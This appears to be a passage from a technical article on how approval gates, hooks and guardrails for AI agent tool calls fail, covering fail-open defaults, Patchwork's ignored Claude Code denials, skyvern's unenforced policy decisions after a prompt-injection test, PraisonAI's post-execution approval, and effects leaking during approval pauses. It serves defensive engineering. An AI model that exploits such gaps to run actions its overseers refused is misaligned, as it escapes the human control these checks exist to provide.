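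A faulty configuration can also remove a gate. According to GitHub's documentation, its Copilot agent logs and skips a malformed hook but loads the valid ones in the same file. If the skipped hook was the gate, later calls run without that check and raise no error, so a setting that blocks calls on error has no effect. AegisAgent, a project that builds an authorization server for agents, has a stricter rule. According to its *Fail-closed behavior guide*, the server refuses to start if it can't parse its policy file, and it denies any call that no policy covers.

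### The break-even point

*PolicyGuard*'s argument compares the cost of one mistake with the cost of another. The choice also depends on how often each occurs. Let n be the number of calls on which the gate fails, p the share of those calls that should be refused, L the average loss from one wrongly run call, and b the average cost of one needless block. Failing open runs all n calls and failing closed blocks them all, so the losses are:

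```
failing open:     n · p · L
failing closed:   n · (1 − p) · b

failing closed is better when   pL > (1 − p)b
or, equivalently,               L/b > (1 − p)/p
```

If an agent system makes 10,000 calls a day and its gate fails on 0.5% of them, 50 calls are affected. With p = 2%, one of those 50 should be refused. Failing open lets that call run, and failing closed needlessly blocks the other 49, so failing closed is better only if L, the loss from a wrongful run, exceeds 49b, where b is the loss from a needless block. If the wrongful run is an $80 refund, the break-even value of b is $80/49, or about $1.63. A shop that loses $1 in staff time and goodwill on each delayed refund should therefore block, while one that loses $2 should let the refunds through.

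| p, the share of affected calls that should be refused | Failing closed is better if L exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 199b |
| 2% | 49b |
| 10% | 9b |
| 25% | 3b |
| 50% | b |

The number of calls made while the gate is unavailable doesn't affect whether blocking or allowing is better, because it is the same under both defaults. A gate that rarely fails makes the choice matter less but doesn't favor either default. The gate's accuracy is also irrelevant to the choice, because neither default uses the gate's decisions.

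The gate's accuracy matters when an operator estimates p from its log, because the log shows how often the gate refuses, not how often it should. The baggage gate of Reddy and colleagues refused 42 times, but only 2 of those refusals were correct, so counting refusals would overstate its true catches by a factor of 21. Their cancellation gate made 161 blocks, all correct, so its log would be a far better guide, although it would omit any violations the gate missed.

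L is an average, so a single enormous loss can make it large even if the typical loss is small. The harm from a block, b, may grow with the length of the outage, since a customer who waits a week for a refund is worse off than one who waits five minutes.

### When failures are not random

The 2% in this example would be right for a power cut, which affects calls regardless of what they request. Other failures depend on the call. Styra's troubleshooting guide for Open Policy Agent, a program that evaluates written policies, describes policies so slow that the program returns an error instead of an answer, and recommends looking for loops over very large datasets. A request to refund 5,000 orders is more likely to be a mistake than a request to refund one, and if the amount of data depends on the call, it is also more likely to exceed the time limit.

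Let q be the share of all calls that should be refused, and suppose the gate fails k times as often on those calls as on legitimate ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds among the affected calls are k times the odds among all calls:

```
p/(1 − p) = k · q/(1 − q)
```

With q = 2% and k = 5, p is 5/54, or about 9.3%, and the break-even falls from 49b to 9.8b. The shop that loses $2 on each delayed refund should now block, because $80 is more than $19.60.

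If a gate fails mainly under the load of a holiday sale, most of the affected calls are ordinary purchases and returns, so k may instead be below 1. An operator can measure p by saving the affected calls and running them through the gate once it recovers.

### The settings in Kubernetes and Envoy

Older infrastructure software already has an explicit setting for this choice. Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines, can send a request to create or change something to an outside service, called an admission webhook, that judges or modifies the request before it takes effect. Envoy, a proxy that passes network requests between programs, can check each request with an authorization service. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* and Envoy's *External Authorization* define the two settings, both of which block requests by default when the service is unavailable.

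| | Kubernetes admission webhooks | Envoy external authorization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting | `failurePolicy` | `failure_mode_allow` |
| Lets the request through | `Ignore` | `true` |
| Blocks the request | `Fail` (default) | `false` (default) |
| Default time limit | 10 seconds | 200 milliseconds |

Choosing whether to block or allow also involves choosing a time limit, because a slow answer counts as a failure. Envoy's 200-millisecond limit would be far too short for many gates that consult a language model. Kubernetes allows limits of 1 to 30 seconds, which are still too short for most gates that consult a person.

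Kubernetes labels each rejection with its cause, so an administrator can see whether a webhook rejected the request or failed to answer. Envoy keeps separate counts of denials, errors, and requests allowed only because `failure_mode_allow` was true. An agent integration that fails open should keep that last count too, because it is the n in the break-even calculation.

These settings apply only to failures that the platform can detect, and a layer like the Gemini CLI enforcer that Weng and colleagues examined would hide them. Envoy's *Authorization service (proto)* offers a way around this: an authorization service can report an internal error to the proxy, which then applies `failure_mode_allow` as if the service had not answered.

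Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends failing open in one case, when a webhook modifies requests, for instance by filling in a missing setting. This keeps the webhook's downtime from stopping compliant requests. The document also recommends having a separate validating check examine the final result. Similarly, a gate that rewrites an agent's tool call arguments can fail open safely if a second gate checks the final call and fails closed.

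The same guide describes how blocking can cause a deadlock. If two webhooks each check the programs the other needs to start, and both go down together, neither can restart. An agent that maintains its own infrastructure could get stuck the same way if restarting the gate required the gate's approval.

Products built on a platform can also choose a different default from the platform's. KEDA, a tool that scales programs on Kubernetes, sets `failurePolicy` to `Ignore` by default, according to *Admission Webhooks* in its version 2.14 documentation. Users who want its checks enforced during an outage must change the setting.

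### Failures that someone can cause

The break-even calculation assumes that gate failures are accidental. Someone who can cause them can choose which calls go unchecked, so p, the share of affected calls that should be refused, can approach 1. Suppose accidental failures affect 50 calls a day, one of which should be refused, and an attacker adds 200 bad calls. Then 201 of the 250 affected calls should be refused, and failing closed is better even if a wrongful run does only a quarter as much harm as a needless block.

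This has happened to Envoy at least twice. A security advisory on GitHub describes a flaw that let clients make the proxy send invalid requests to the authorization service. NVD's *CVE-2023-27488 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, describes another, in which certain malformed input from a client had the same effect. Both flaws let unauthorized requests through only where an operator had set `failure_mode_allow` to true. Envoy fixed the 2023 flaw in version 1.26.0 and in updates to four older versions. For anyone who could not upgrade, the security company Rapid7 listed a workaround of setting `failure_mode_allow` to false.

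Outsiders may be able to trigger an error in the approval check because they often supply the arguments in an agent's tool calls. For example, a customer's message can end up in a refund call and then in the check's input. An operator who chose to fail open based on past outages should therefore ask whether outside text could trigger the error.

Failing closed has its own risk, because an attacker can stop legitimate work by breaking the gate. The harm depends on how many users the failure affects. In both Envoy cases, the failed check seems to have concerned only the sender's own request, so blocking it would not have affected other users. If one bad input can crash the gate for everyone, the gate needs repair whether it fails open or closed.

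### Options between the two defaults

One setting for all tools is rarely right, because L varies widely between calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* grades harm from agents' actions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a production database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. Developers can work out the break-even separately for each kind of tool. A sample Kubernetes configuration similarly varies the setting by type of request, using `Ignore` for general requests and `Fail` for requests that change who has access to what.

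Read-only calls are the usual candidates for failing open because they change nothing, but they can still disclose data irreversibly. When its audit log is full, AegisAgent allows low-risk reads but denies calls that change something or carry high risk. If the AegisAgent server is unreachable, the client library blocks reads too. To allow reads during a complete outage, an integration has to store its own list of read-only tools, because the gate is unavailable to classify them.

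Retrying the check a fixed number of times helps with brief faults. If failures were independent, one retry would cut the 50 affected calls a day to 0.25, or one every four days. But real outages last longer than a few seconds, and a call that is too large to check will fail every time. Suppose retries clear 40 of the 49 legitimate calls but not the bad one. The remaining ten calls then have p = 10%, and the break-even drops to 9b, which strengthens the case for blocking them. The system also needs a rule for calls that still can't be checked after the last retry. According to GoLinuxCloud's *Allow Trusted Images with ImagePolicyWebhook*, a tutorial on a separate Kubernetes check for software images, that check retries and then applies a setting named `defaultAllow`.

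The integration can also hold the call for a person to review. GitLab's "Always Ask" mode does this in normal operation. It pauses execution and shows the user the tool's name and a description of the action, with buttons to approve or reject it. Suppose a review costs c per call, including the cost of the customer's wait, and the reviewer judges correctly. Holding the call then has a lower expected cost than either blocking or allowing it when c is below both pL and (1 − p)b. For the $80 refund with p = 2% and b = $2, these are $1.60 and $1.96, so c must be below $1.60. At $24 an hour, that gives the reviewer at most four minutes per refund, and less once the cost of the customer's wait is included. Held calls must also expire, or an employee may approve a refund that the shop has since paid by other means.

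Some actions should remain available however long the gate is down, because blocking is a safe default only if doing nothing is safe. A robot that is already moving, for example, needs permission to stop. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, rejects ordinary actions when its gate fails, but it authorizes a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, moving to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. It allows each of these only under narrow conditions on the robot's state.

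## Denials that are recorded but never enforced

A gate can be running, answer in time and correctly refuse a second refund for order 1042, and the shop may still pay it. Several pieces of code stand between the refusal and the payment provider, often from different companies, and each has to pass the refusal on in a form that the next one recognizes. The refusal travels like this:

1. The gate decides to refuse. It writes "refused" to its log and puts the verdict in a reply.
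2. The integration looks for the verdict in a particular place, such as a field with a fixed name, or the exit code (the number a program returns when it ends). If the gate put it anywhere else, the integration finds nothing.
3. The integration compares the verdict with the values it knows. An unfamiliar value may count as accept.
4. If several gates or permission settings apply, the integration merges their verdicts. A permissive setting may override the refusal.
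5. The dispatcher should act on the merged verdict, but it may start the tool without reading it.

The log entry dates from the first step, so it looks the same whether or not the refund went out.

### Patchwork's unrecognized reply

Patchwork's *Security Advisory* (2026) describes a critical bug that came down to field names. Patchwork is a program that checks the actions of coding agents against written policies and keeps an audit trail. It connects to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through a PreToolUse hook, which Claude Code runs just before each tool call. When a policy forbade a call, Patchwork logged the denial and returned this:

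```json
{
  "allow": false,
  "reason": "[Patchwork] File matches deny pattern"
}
```

Claude Code expected this:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "[Patchwork] File matches deny pattern"
  }
}
```

Claude Code ignores fields it doesn't recognize, and it didn't recognize `allow` or `reason`, so it treated the reply as "no opinion" and went ahead with the call.

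The bug affected every denial from the hook's introduction in February 2026 until the fix on 16 April. These included denials of access to passwords and SSH keys, of destructive commands such as `rm -rf`, and of anything above the user's chosen risk level. They also included the denials that Patchwork issued when it hit an internal error. Its error handler correctly denied the call, but it sent the denial in the same unrecognized format, so the integration failed open.

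During a routine review of the audit trail, someone noticed that one tool call had two entries, "denied" at 19:55:42 and "completed" at 19:55:43. The second entry came from a hook that Claude Code runs only after a tool has finished, so the call must have run.

The fix, released in version 0.6.4, changed three files: one that produces policy denials, one that produces denials on internal errors, and one that holds the TypeScript definition of a valid reply. The compiler had reported no error because that definition contained the same mistake as the code. Patchwork had thorough tests of its policies and of the hook's output, but none that checked whether Claude Code stopped. A release two weeks earlier had corrected another format error in the same hook system, but not this one.

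After the fix, Patchwork retested six forbidden actions, from reading an SSH key to `git push --force`, and Claude Code blocked all six. These were all ordinary policy denials. The advisory lists no retest of denials caused by internal errors, which the bug had also affected.

The advisory's statement that the denied actions ran anyway probably overstates the damage for some of them. When a hook gives no decision, Claude Code falls back on its own permission rules, which by default require the user to approve most shell commands. A user may have had a chance to stop a forced push, though anyone who trusted Patchwork would have assumed that its policy already allowed the push. File reads need no approval by default, so there was no other check to stop the agent from reading the passwords.

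### The decision that skyvern never reads

A refusal can also get as far as the dispatcher and have no effect there. Weng and colleagues found this in skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser and has a policy engine to judge its actions. In their test, content under an attacker's control led the model to propose a harmful click. The policy engine denied the click in every run, but the code that carries out actions never reads the decision. In outline, code with this defect looks like this:

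```
decision = policy.evaluate(click)
record(decision)
browser.perform(click)
```

This error is easy to miss because the denial is correct and properly formatted, and a reader who skims the code sees a policy check directly above the action. A compiler that warns about unused results would not catch it either, because recording the decision counts as using it.

The attack succeeded in four of five runs. In the fifth, the model most likely flagged the click as a link to another domain, since no code acts on the policy engine's denial. Weng and colleagues tried several phrasings of the attack, kept the first that worked, and repeated it five times, so the result does not estimate how often skyvern would misbehave in normal use. They reported the defect privately to the maintainers.

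They summarize the mechanism as a policy that "only observes". Operators sometimes want this for a week or two, to see what a new rule would block before they enforce it. A program that can either observe or enforce should record the active mode next to each denial. Otherwise, the log of a trial looks the same as the log of a policy that blocks calls.

### What blocks a call in Claude Code

Patchwork's programmers had assumed a reply format instead of checking it, but the real format is complicated enough that someone who does check can still get it wrong. Anthropic's current reference for hooks describes it in detail. Once the model has produced a tool call, Claude Code finds the hooks registered for that tool, starts them in parallel and sends each one the tool's name and arguments. The commonest kind is a command hook, which is a script on the user's machine. It can block the call in two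 ways:

- It can exit with code 2 and write the reason to its error output.
- It can exit with code 0 and print a JSON object whose `permissionDecision` is "deny". The other permitted values are "allow", "ask" and "defer".

Every other answer also has a meaning. Since version 2.1.295, hooks can include the setting `onFailure: "block"`, which changes some of those meanings.

| What the hook does | By default | With `onFailure: "block"` |
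| --- | --- | --- |
| exits 2, whatever it prints | blocks | blocks |
| exits 0 with a valid "deny" | blocks | blocks |
| exits 0 with no output, or with plain text | no decision | no decision |
| exits 0 with malformed JSON | no decision | blocks |
| exits 1 with no output | no decision | blocks |
| exits 1 with a valid "deny" | blocks | blocks |
| exits 1 with a valid "allow" | allows | blocks |
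| cannot start, for example because of a mistyped path | no decision | blocks |
| exceeds its time limit (600 seconds unless changed) | no decision | blocks |

"No decision" means the hook does not stop the call, which continues to the permission rules. In some of these cases the user sees an error notice, but it doesn't stop the call either.

The fifth row is easy to get wrong because Unix programs conventionally report failure with exit code 1. A programmer who follows that convention and ends a refused refund with `exit 1` doesn't block the refund. Hooks that run as web services have a similar problem. Web servers normally refuse a request with status 403, "Forbidden", but Claude Code treats any status outside the 200s as a failed hook and lets the call continue. To block the call, the service has to report success and put the denial in the body of its reply.

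The third row is worse, because `onFailure: "block"` doesn't change it. At least three ordinary mistakes turn a refusal into exit code 0 without a readable verdict:

- The user's shell prints a greeting at startup. The greeting lands in front of the hook's JSON, so Claude Code reads the whole output as plain text and misses the "deny" inside it.
- A script runs the policy check and then a second command, such as an upload of usage figures. The check exits with 2, but the script exits with the code of its last line, which is 0. Anthropic's own example avoids this by adding `|| exit $?` after the check.
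- The hook catches its own errors and says nothing. One developer, redpa, in *Your Claude Code hooks probably fail open*, describes a widely copied pattern in which the handler around the safety check is empty. If the check crashes, the hook prints nothing and exits normally.

redpa's repair is a small library in which a guard blocks if its check throws an error. This has to happen inside the hook, because Claude Code cannot tell a swallowed error from a hook with nothing to report. For a plain refusal, exit code 2 is the sturdier signal, since it doesn't depend on the printed text at all. Under the current rules, Patchwork's denials would have worked with the wrong JSON if the hook had also exited with 2.

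Even the effect of exit code 2 depends on the event. The PermissionRequest hook, which runs just before Claude Code asks the user for permission, ignores exit code 2 and accepts a denial only from the `decision.behavior` field. Hooks that run after a tool call use a top-level `decision` field with the value "block", which is too late to prevent the tool's effect. A programmer who copies a working denial from one event to another may end up with one that does nothing.

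The default response to a hook failure also varies. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a timeout blocks the call if the developer supplies the hook as a function inside the program. On Windows, a failed command hook can block the call if the machine lacks Git Bash, a Unix-style shell. Once the user installs Git for Windows, the same hook with the same settings no longer blocks the call when it fails. Anyone who relies on a guard should therefore set `onFailure` explicitly.

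### When verdicts disagree

A refund may face one hook that checks the amount, another that looks for duplicates, and a permission rule that the shop's administrator wrote. If two hooks disagree, Claude Code applies the strictest answer, in the order Anthropic gives for PreToolUse hooks:

```
deny  >  defer  >  ask  >  allow
```

AANA's contract ranks its four verdicts the same way. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes a similar order for Claude Code, which checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. Claude Code applies the deny and ask rules whatever a hook returns, so a hook's "allow" cannot cancel an administrator's "deny". A hook that exits with code 2 also stops the call, even if an allow rule covers it.

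| Hook's answer | Matching permission rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| allow | deny | blocked |
| allow | ask | user decides |
| deny | allow | blocked |
| no decision | allow | runs |
| no decision | deny | blocked |

This is a sound design, but every part of the product has to follow it. Anthropic's changelog lists a bug, since fixed, in which a user's allow rules bypassed an administrator's ask rules, so tool calls could run without the confirmation the organization required.

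A hook that returns "defer" or "ask" does not always stop a tool call. "Defer" works only when another program runs Claude Code non-interactively and the model makes a single tool call in that turn. In an interactive session, Claude Code logs a warning and ignores the hook's result. If the model makes several calls at once, Claude Code ignores the "defer" and sends the call through the normal permission flow, where an allow rule would let it run. In auto mode, where a classifier decides most permission questions, "ask" produces no prompt for the tool that delivers a subordinate agent's report, so the call runs unless the hook returns "deny" instead. A hook author who needs to block a call is safer denying it with an explanation than asking or deferring.

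Cursor user ragnoroct reports a broader version of this problem in the feature request *Support authoritative `allow`, `deny`, and `ask` verdicts from hooks*. According to the request, Cursor's hooks can return `allow`, `deny` and `ask`, but only `deny` makes a real difference, and `ask` doesn't override the editor's stored list of approved commands. An approved command would then run without confirmation even if a hook returned `ask`. This is one user's account, and Cursor may have changed the behavior since.

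### What it means to return nothing

Most of these defects result in the integration not receiving the verdict it was waiting for. What happens next depends on how the designers chose to handle a missing verdict.

In Symfony AI, a set of PHP components for building agents, a tool call runs unless a listener stops it. Symfony's *Human-in-the-Loop Tool Confirmation* explains that the program notifies any listener the developer has registered of each tool call. The listener can stop the call by running `deny()` or by supplying its own result so that the tool never starts. Strands Agents' *Lesson 5*, a tutorial for another agent framework, follows the same convention. Its hook can block a call by setting `cancel_tool` or pause it with `interrupt()`, and if the hook returns without doing either, the tool runs.

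This convention suits listeners that only count or log calls, and most listeners don't need to act on most calls. The tutorial's deletion guard, for example, returns immediately for every tool except `delete_file`. But a forgotten branch, such as one for "defer", can't be distinguished from a decision to allow.

In Claude Code, a hook that exits with 0 and prints nothing neither approves nor refuses the tool call, so the permission rules decide. Anthropic now states this directly in its documentation: "staying silent doesn't approve it." An earlier version of the same example labelled the silent exit "allow the command", which is easy to misread because, unlike a silent exit, a hook that returns "allow" can skip the permission prompt.

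| | A silent listener or hook | What can still stop the refund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symfony AI | allows the call | another listener that denies it |
| Strands Agents | allows the call | another hook that cancels or pauses it |
| Claude Code | abstains | another hook, a permission rule, or the user at the prompt |

When a hook returns no decision on a call, passing the call to the next permission check is safer than running it, but how safe depends on that check. If a denial is lost, a user who approves shell commands one at a time will still be prompted, but the call will run if the user has switched off permission prompts or has an allow rule that covers the tool. The same defect can therefore be harmless on one machine and serious on another, and a developer who tests with prompts switched on may never notice it.

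Symfony's guide also recommends a stricter layer on top of the silent convention. A policy returns one of three named values, Allow, Deny or AskUser. The listener simply returns for Allow, calls `deny()` for Deny, and asks the user for anything else, treating any answer except "y" as no. If somebody later adds a fourth value and forgets to update the listener, it asks the user instead of letting the tool run. But the listener still returns nothing for an allowed call, so the component that starts the tool cannot distinguish an approved refund from one that no listener examined.

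### Repairing the refund call

The repair has to make an accept something that the dispatcher receives, and never something that it infers. The first part is a closed set of verdicts. The program lists the permitted values once, as a type, and converts every reply into one of them at the point where it arrives. A reply that fits none of them raises an error. The set needs one value beyond the usual five, for a gate that has no opinion about a call:

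```
enum Verdict:        # from mildest to strictest
    ABSTAIN, ACCEPT, ASK, DEFER, REVISE, REFUSE
```

The order of the last four affects only what happens after the program holds the call. Revise outranks ask and defer here because confirming an $80 refund is pointless if the agent is about to change it to $60.

The second part merges the verdicts and keeps the strictest:

```
function judge(call, gates):
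    result = ABSTAIN
    for gate in gates:
        try:
            verdict = parse_verdict(gate.check(call))
        on any exception:
            verdict = REFUSE
        result = stricter(result, verdict)
    return result

if judge(call, gates) == ACCEPT:
    issue_refund(order, amount, card)
else:
    return "blocked"
```

Programmers often start a loop like this with ACCEPT and let each gate make the result stricter. This works as long as at least one gate returns a verdict. If none does, the result stays ACCEPT, and the refund goes out even though no gate accepted it. Starting from ABSTAIN avoids this, because the dispatcher doesn't run the call on ABSTAIN.

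Here is the refund under three ways of merging. One gate checks the amount, and the other checks for an earlier refund of the same order. All three merging methods use the parser and error handler above.

| Amount gate | Duplicate gate | One accept is enough | Strictest, starting from ACCEPT | Strictest, starting from ABSTAIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| accept | accept | pays | pays | pays |
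| accept | refuse | pays | blocks | blocks |
| accept | "warn", which is not in the set | pays | blocks | blocks |
| accept | no answer in time | pays | blocks | blocks |
| abstain | abstain | blocks | pays | blocks |
| not loaded | not loaded | blocks | pays | blocks |
| accept | abstain | pays | pays | pays |
| accept | not loaded | pays | pays | pays |

The last two rows show that merging verdicts cannot make up for a verdict that was never supplied. If order 1042 has already been refunded and the duplicate gate is missing from the configuration, the amount gate's accept is the only verdict, and all three versions pay the refund again. The refund tool should therefore list the gates that must accept each refund, and refuse if any of them abstains or is missing.

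The parser has to be strict at the boundary between two companies' programs, because a type protects only the program that contains it. Patchwork's type for its replies was wrong, so only Claude Code could have detected the invalid reply. Rejecting every unknown field would have caught the bug, but it would also make an older receiver reject a valid reply from a newer gate that had added a harmless field, which is why many formats ignore unknown fields. A milder rule would have been enough here, one that treats an empty reply as an abstention but a reply with text and no recognized field as an error.

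None of this would have repaired skyvern, whose dispatch code could have ignored a perfectly typed and merged verdict as easily as it ignored the original one. For that, the tool itself has to require the verdict:

```
permit = authorize(call, gates)    # raises an error unless judge() returns ACCEPT
issue_refund(permit)
```

Only `authorize` can create a permit, and `issue_refund` takes the order, amount and card from the permit instead of from the model's call. If someone deletes the first line here, `issue_refund` has no permit and the program fails before issuing a refund. In the outline of the browser agent, the click would still happen if a programmer deleted the line that consults the policy.

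## Tools that run before or during the decision

A tool that requires a permit cannot start until the gate has accepted the call. Many integrations don't enforce this order, so a tool may start while the gate is still deciding, or before anything has consulted the gate. If the agent has already sent the $80 when an employee refuses, the refusal comes too late to prevent the payment, even if the program reads it correctly and stops immediately.

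### PraisonAI's approval callback

PraisonAI is a framework for building agents. Its TypeScript package has a function, `createAgentLoop()`, that takes an optional callback named `onToolCall`. A comment in the code labels the callback "for approval", and the accompanying example asks a user whether to run the tool and returns the answer. In outline, the loop did this:

```
result = generate_text(messages, tools)   # gets the model's calls and runs them
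for call in result.tool_calls:
    if not on_tool_call(call):
        finish_reason = "tool_rejected"
        break
```

The function in the first line comes from AI SDK, a library that PraisonAI builds on. It automatically runs any tool that comes with executable code, unless the developer has set up approval in AI SDK itself. The customer would already have had the money by the time the callback asked an employee about the refund. The loop would then have returned "tool_rejected", so a count of rejected refunds would have included one that the shop had paid.

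The flaw, CVE-2026-57137, affects versions 1.4.0 through 1.7.1, and version 1.7.2 fixes it, according to GitLab's vulnerability database entry *npm PraisonAI AgentLoop onToolCall approval runs after tool execution* (2026). Corgea's entry under the same title describes a test of version 1.7.1 with a callback that always refuses and a harmless tool that adds one to a counter. The program recorded "tool-executed" and then "approval-denied", and the counter stood at 1. Version 1.3.6 did not yet offer `createAgentLoop()`, and all six later versions that the reporter tested had the flaw, so the callback had probably never worked as an approval check.

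Its severity score of 8.8 out of 10 is based on an application that accepts prompts from less trusted users and gives the agent powerful tools. The entry describes no attack on a real application.

Corgea's entry suggests two fixes. PraisonAI could give the model descriptions of the tools without their executable code, collect the proposed calls, ask for approval, and run only the approved ones. In the test, this version left the counter at 0. Alternatively, PraisonAI could pass the approval requirement to AI SDK through the SDK's `needsApproval` setting, which pauses before the tool runs.

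### Guardrails that run alongside the agent

Developers may also choose to run a check and an agent at the same time to save time. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has input guardrails, which examine the user's message and stop the run if they find a problem. According to *Guardrails*, part of the SDK's TypeScript documentation, these start alongside the model and its tool calls by default. The agent may therefore have already run tools when a guardrail stops the run.

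Suppose a guardrail takes two seconds to recognize a fraudulent message, and the agent takes a second and a half to propose and pay the refund. The agent then pays the refund half a second before the guardrail stops the run. If the model is slow during testing, the guardrail stops the run first and the refund appears to be safely blocked. A later switch to a faster model could then let the refund through, even if the guardrail hasn't changed.

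Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the guardrail finish before the model starts. OpenAI's more recent guide, *Guardrails and human review*, recommends this when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and recommends parallel guardrails when speed matters more than avoiding "speculative work". That phrase describes wasted computation better than a refund issued before the guardrail finishes.

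Even a blocking input guardrail checks only the customer's message, before the model has proposed any refund. The SDK's tool guardrails and approvals apply to the tool call. A tool guardrail can reject a call before the tool runs, although this check does not cover some built-in tools. If the developer marks a tool with `needsApproval`, the run records a request for approval instead of executing the tool. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

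Some users expected input guardrails to work this way from the start. In *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*, rach (2025) proposed a change to the Python SDK because an agent could cause a side effect before its guardrail triggered. The project closed the proposal without merging it. A few months later, in *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, adeelmc reported the same behavior as a bug, having assumed that no tool would run after the guardrail raised its error. OpenAI now documents the behavior and offers the blocking setting, but developers have to change the default to avoid the problem.

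### Four clauses and six frameworks

A pause for human approval looks safer than a parallel guardrail because the program appears to stop. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tests whether it does. This preprint is by one independent researcher, who also built the repair it recommends, though he has made his test code and logs available for review.

Khan first wrote down what an operator would expect from a program's stop controls. A run here is one execution of an agent's workflow, and a gated effect is an effect that is supposed to need a decision.

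- **B1:** While a run waits for approval, none of its gated effects happens.
- **B2:** A rejected effect never happens.
- **B3:** Each effect happens at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
- **B4:** Once the caller sees that a run has stopped, through cancellation or a timeout, no further effect of that run happens.

He then built the smallest workflow that could break each clause, using ordinary functions instead of a model so that the result depended only on the framework. Each "effect" was a line in a log, so he could compare its time with that of the pause, rejection, cancellation or timeout. Khan set the conditions for a failure before running the tests and got the same verdicts in at least three separate environments. The tests show that a failure can occur, but not how often in practice.

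| Framework | Parallel call acts during the pause | Effect repeats on resume | Effect after cancellation | Effect after timeout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | yes | yes | yes, from a worker thread | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | yes | no | yes, from a worker thread | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | yes | no | yes, from a worker thread | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | yes | no | yes, from a worker thread | no |
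| CrewAI 1.15.1 | no approval gate | – | yes, from a worker thread | effect lands late, before the caller hears of the timeout |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In all five frameworks with an approval gate, a parallel tool call ran while the framework was paused for approval, so B1 failed and the rejection came too late to satisfy B2. These five represent four independent designs, because LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no gate to test. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout setting for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding Python program. Those two timeout results therefore apply to a common workaround, not to a feature of either framework.

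### One branch waits while another acts

A model can propose several calls in one turn, and a workflow can run several branches in parallel. Khan calls two actions in the same step "siblings", and uses "sibling leak" for cases where one runs while the other waits for approval. Suppose the shop's agent proposes the refund and, in the same turn, an e-mail telling the customer that the money is on its way. The developer has marked only the refund as needing approval.

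```
step   refund                          e-mail
1      reaches the gate and waits      starts
2      waiting                         reaches the customer
3      program reports a pause         finished
4      employee rejects the refund     too late to stop
```

The employee sees a paused program and may assume that nothing has happened yet. In every leak that Khan traced, the sibling tool call finished before the program returned control to any code that could deliver a decision, so a faster decision would not have prevented it. In a demonstration he ran with a tool that sent a real web request, the request arrived 512 milliseconds before the rejection, but that interval was the delay he had written into the script.

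LangGraph's scheduling explains the leak. The framework runs a workflow in rounds called supersteps, starts every branch that is ready, and begins the next round when all of them have finished. An approval request stops the program from starting another round, but the current round runs to completion. Khan confirmed this with 1,000 randomly generated workflows, each with one approval gate and one to three effects:

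| Where the effect stood | Ran during the pause |
| --- | --- |
| Parallel to the gate, in the same round | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the gate, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| After the gate, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

LangGraph held every effect that came after the approval step on the same branch. A refund placed there waits for approval, but if a developer puts approval and payment on parallel branches, the refund goes out while the employee is still reading the request.

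Khan argues that any framework with parallel branches has to choose among three behaviors. It can make every effect in a step wait for the approval, which loses some of the speed of running in parallel. It can let sibling branches act while the approval is pending. Or it can check each effect just before it happens, using a component that does not depend on the step's schedule. None of the frameworks he tested makes every effect wait.

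### Effects that repeat when a run resumes

An approval may take hours, so a framework saves the state of a run and continues later. LangGraph continues by starting the paused function again from its first line, which repeats anything the function did before the pause:

```
function handle_return(order, amount, card):
    send_email("We are reviewing your refund.")
    decision = interrupt("Refund this order?")    # the run pauses here
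    if decision == "approve":
        issue_refund(order, amount, card)
```

When the employee approves, LangGraph calls `handle_return` again. This time `interrupt` returns the decision immediately and the refund goes out, but the customer has received the e-mail twice. If the first line had paid for a return courier instead, the shop would have paid for two couriers. The employee's approval did not cover either run of that line.

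LangGraph's documentation describes the restart, so developers who have read it can plan for it. Moving the e-mail into a separate, earlier step should prevent it from being sent again. In the 1,000 random workflows, the function containing the gate restarted every time, but each completed effect ran exactly once because it had its own step. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's SDK avoid the repetition by saving completed work and reusing it on resume.

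Khan reported to the LangGraph project that one of its saving modes does not guarantee whether the record of a finished task or the checkpoint that replaces the previous one is written first. After a crash at the same point, one machine repeated the task's effects and another did not, which makes this kind of repetition harder to plan for. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate effect, and contributors have proposed three fixes.

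### Effects after cancellation or a timeout

Suppose the employee notices a mistake and cancels the run while the refund tool is waiting for the payment provider. The program confirms the cancellation, but whether the refund still goes out can depend on how the tool is written.

An asynchronous Python function regularly hands control back to the program, which can stop it at those moments. Cancellation worked in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested such functions. A function that blocks while it waits usually runs on a separate worker thread, so it doesn't hold up the rest of the program. When the run is cancelled, the program stops waiting for that thread, but the thread keeps running and pays the refund. All five Python frameworks failed this way. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous functions kept running, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt one from outside.

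Timeouts have the same cause, but they can also duplicate an action because programs often retry after a timeout. If the program sends a second refund and the first still goes through after the deadline, the customer receives $160.

The frameworks handle timeouts differently, which suggests that they could avoid some of these failures. OpenAI's SDK raises an error during tool setup if a developer tries to attach its timeout to a blocking tool. CrewAI reports the timeout only after the late work has finished, so the caller is never told too early that the tool has stopped, but a ten-second limit does not stop the tool after ten seconds.

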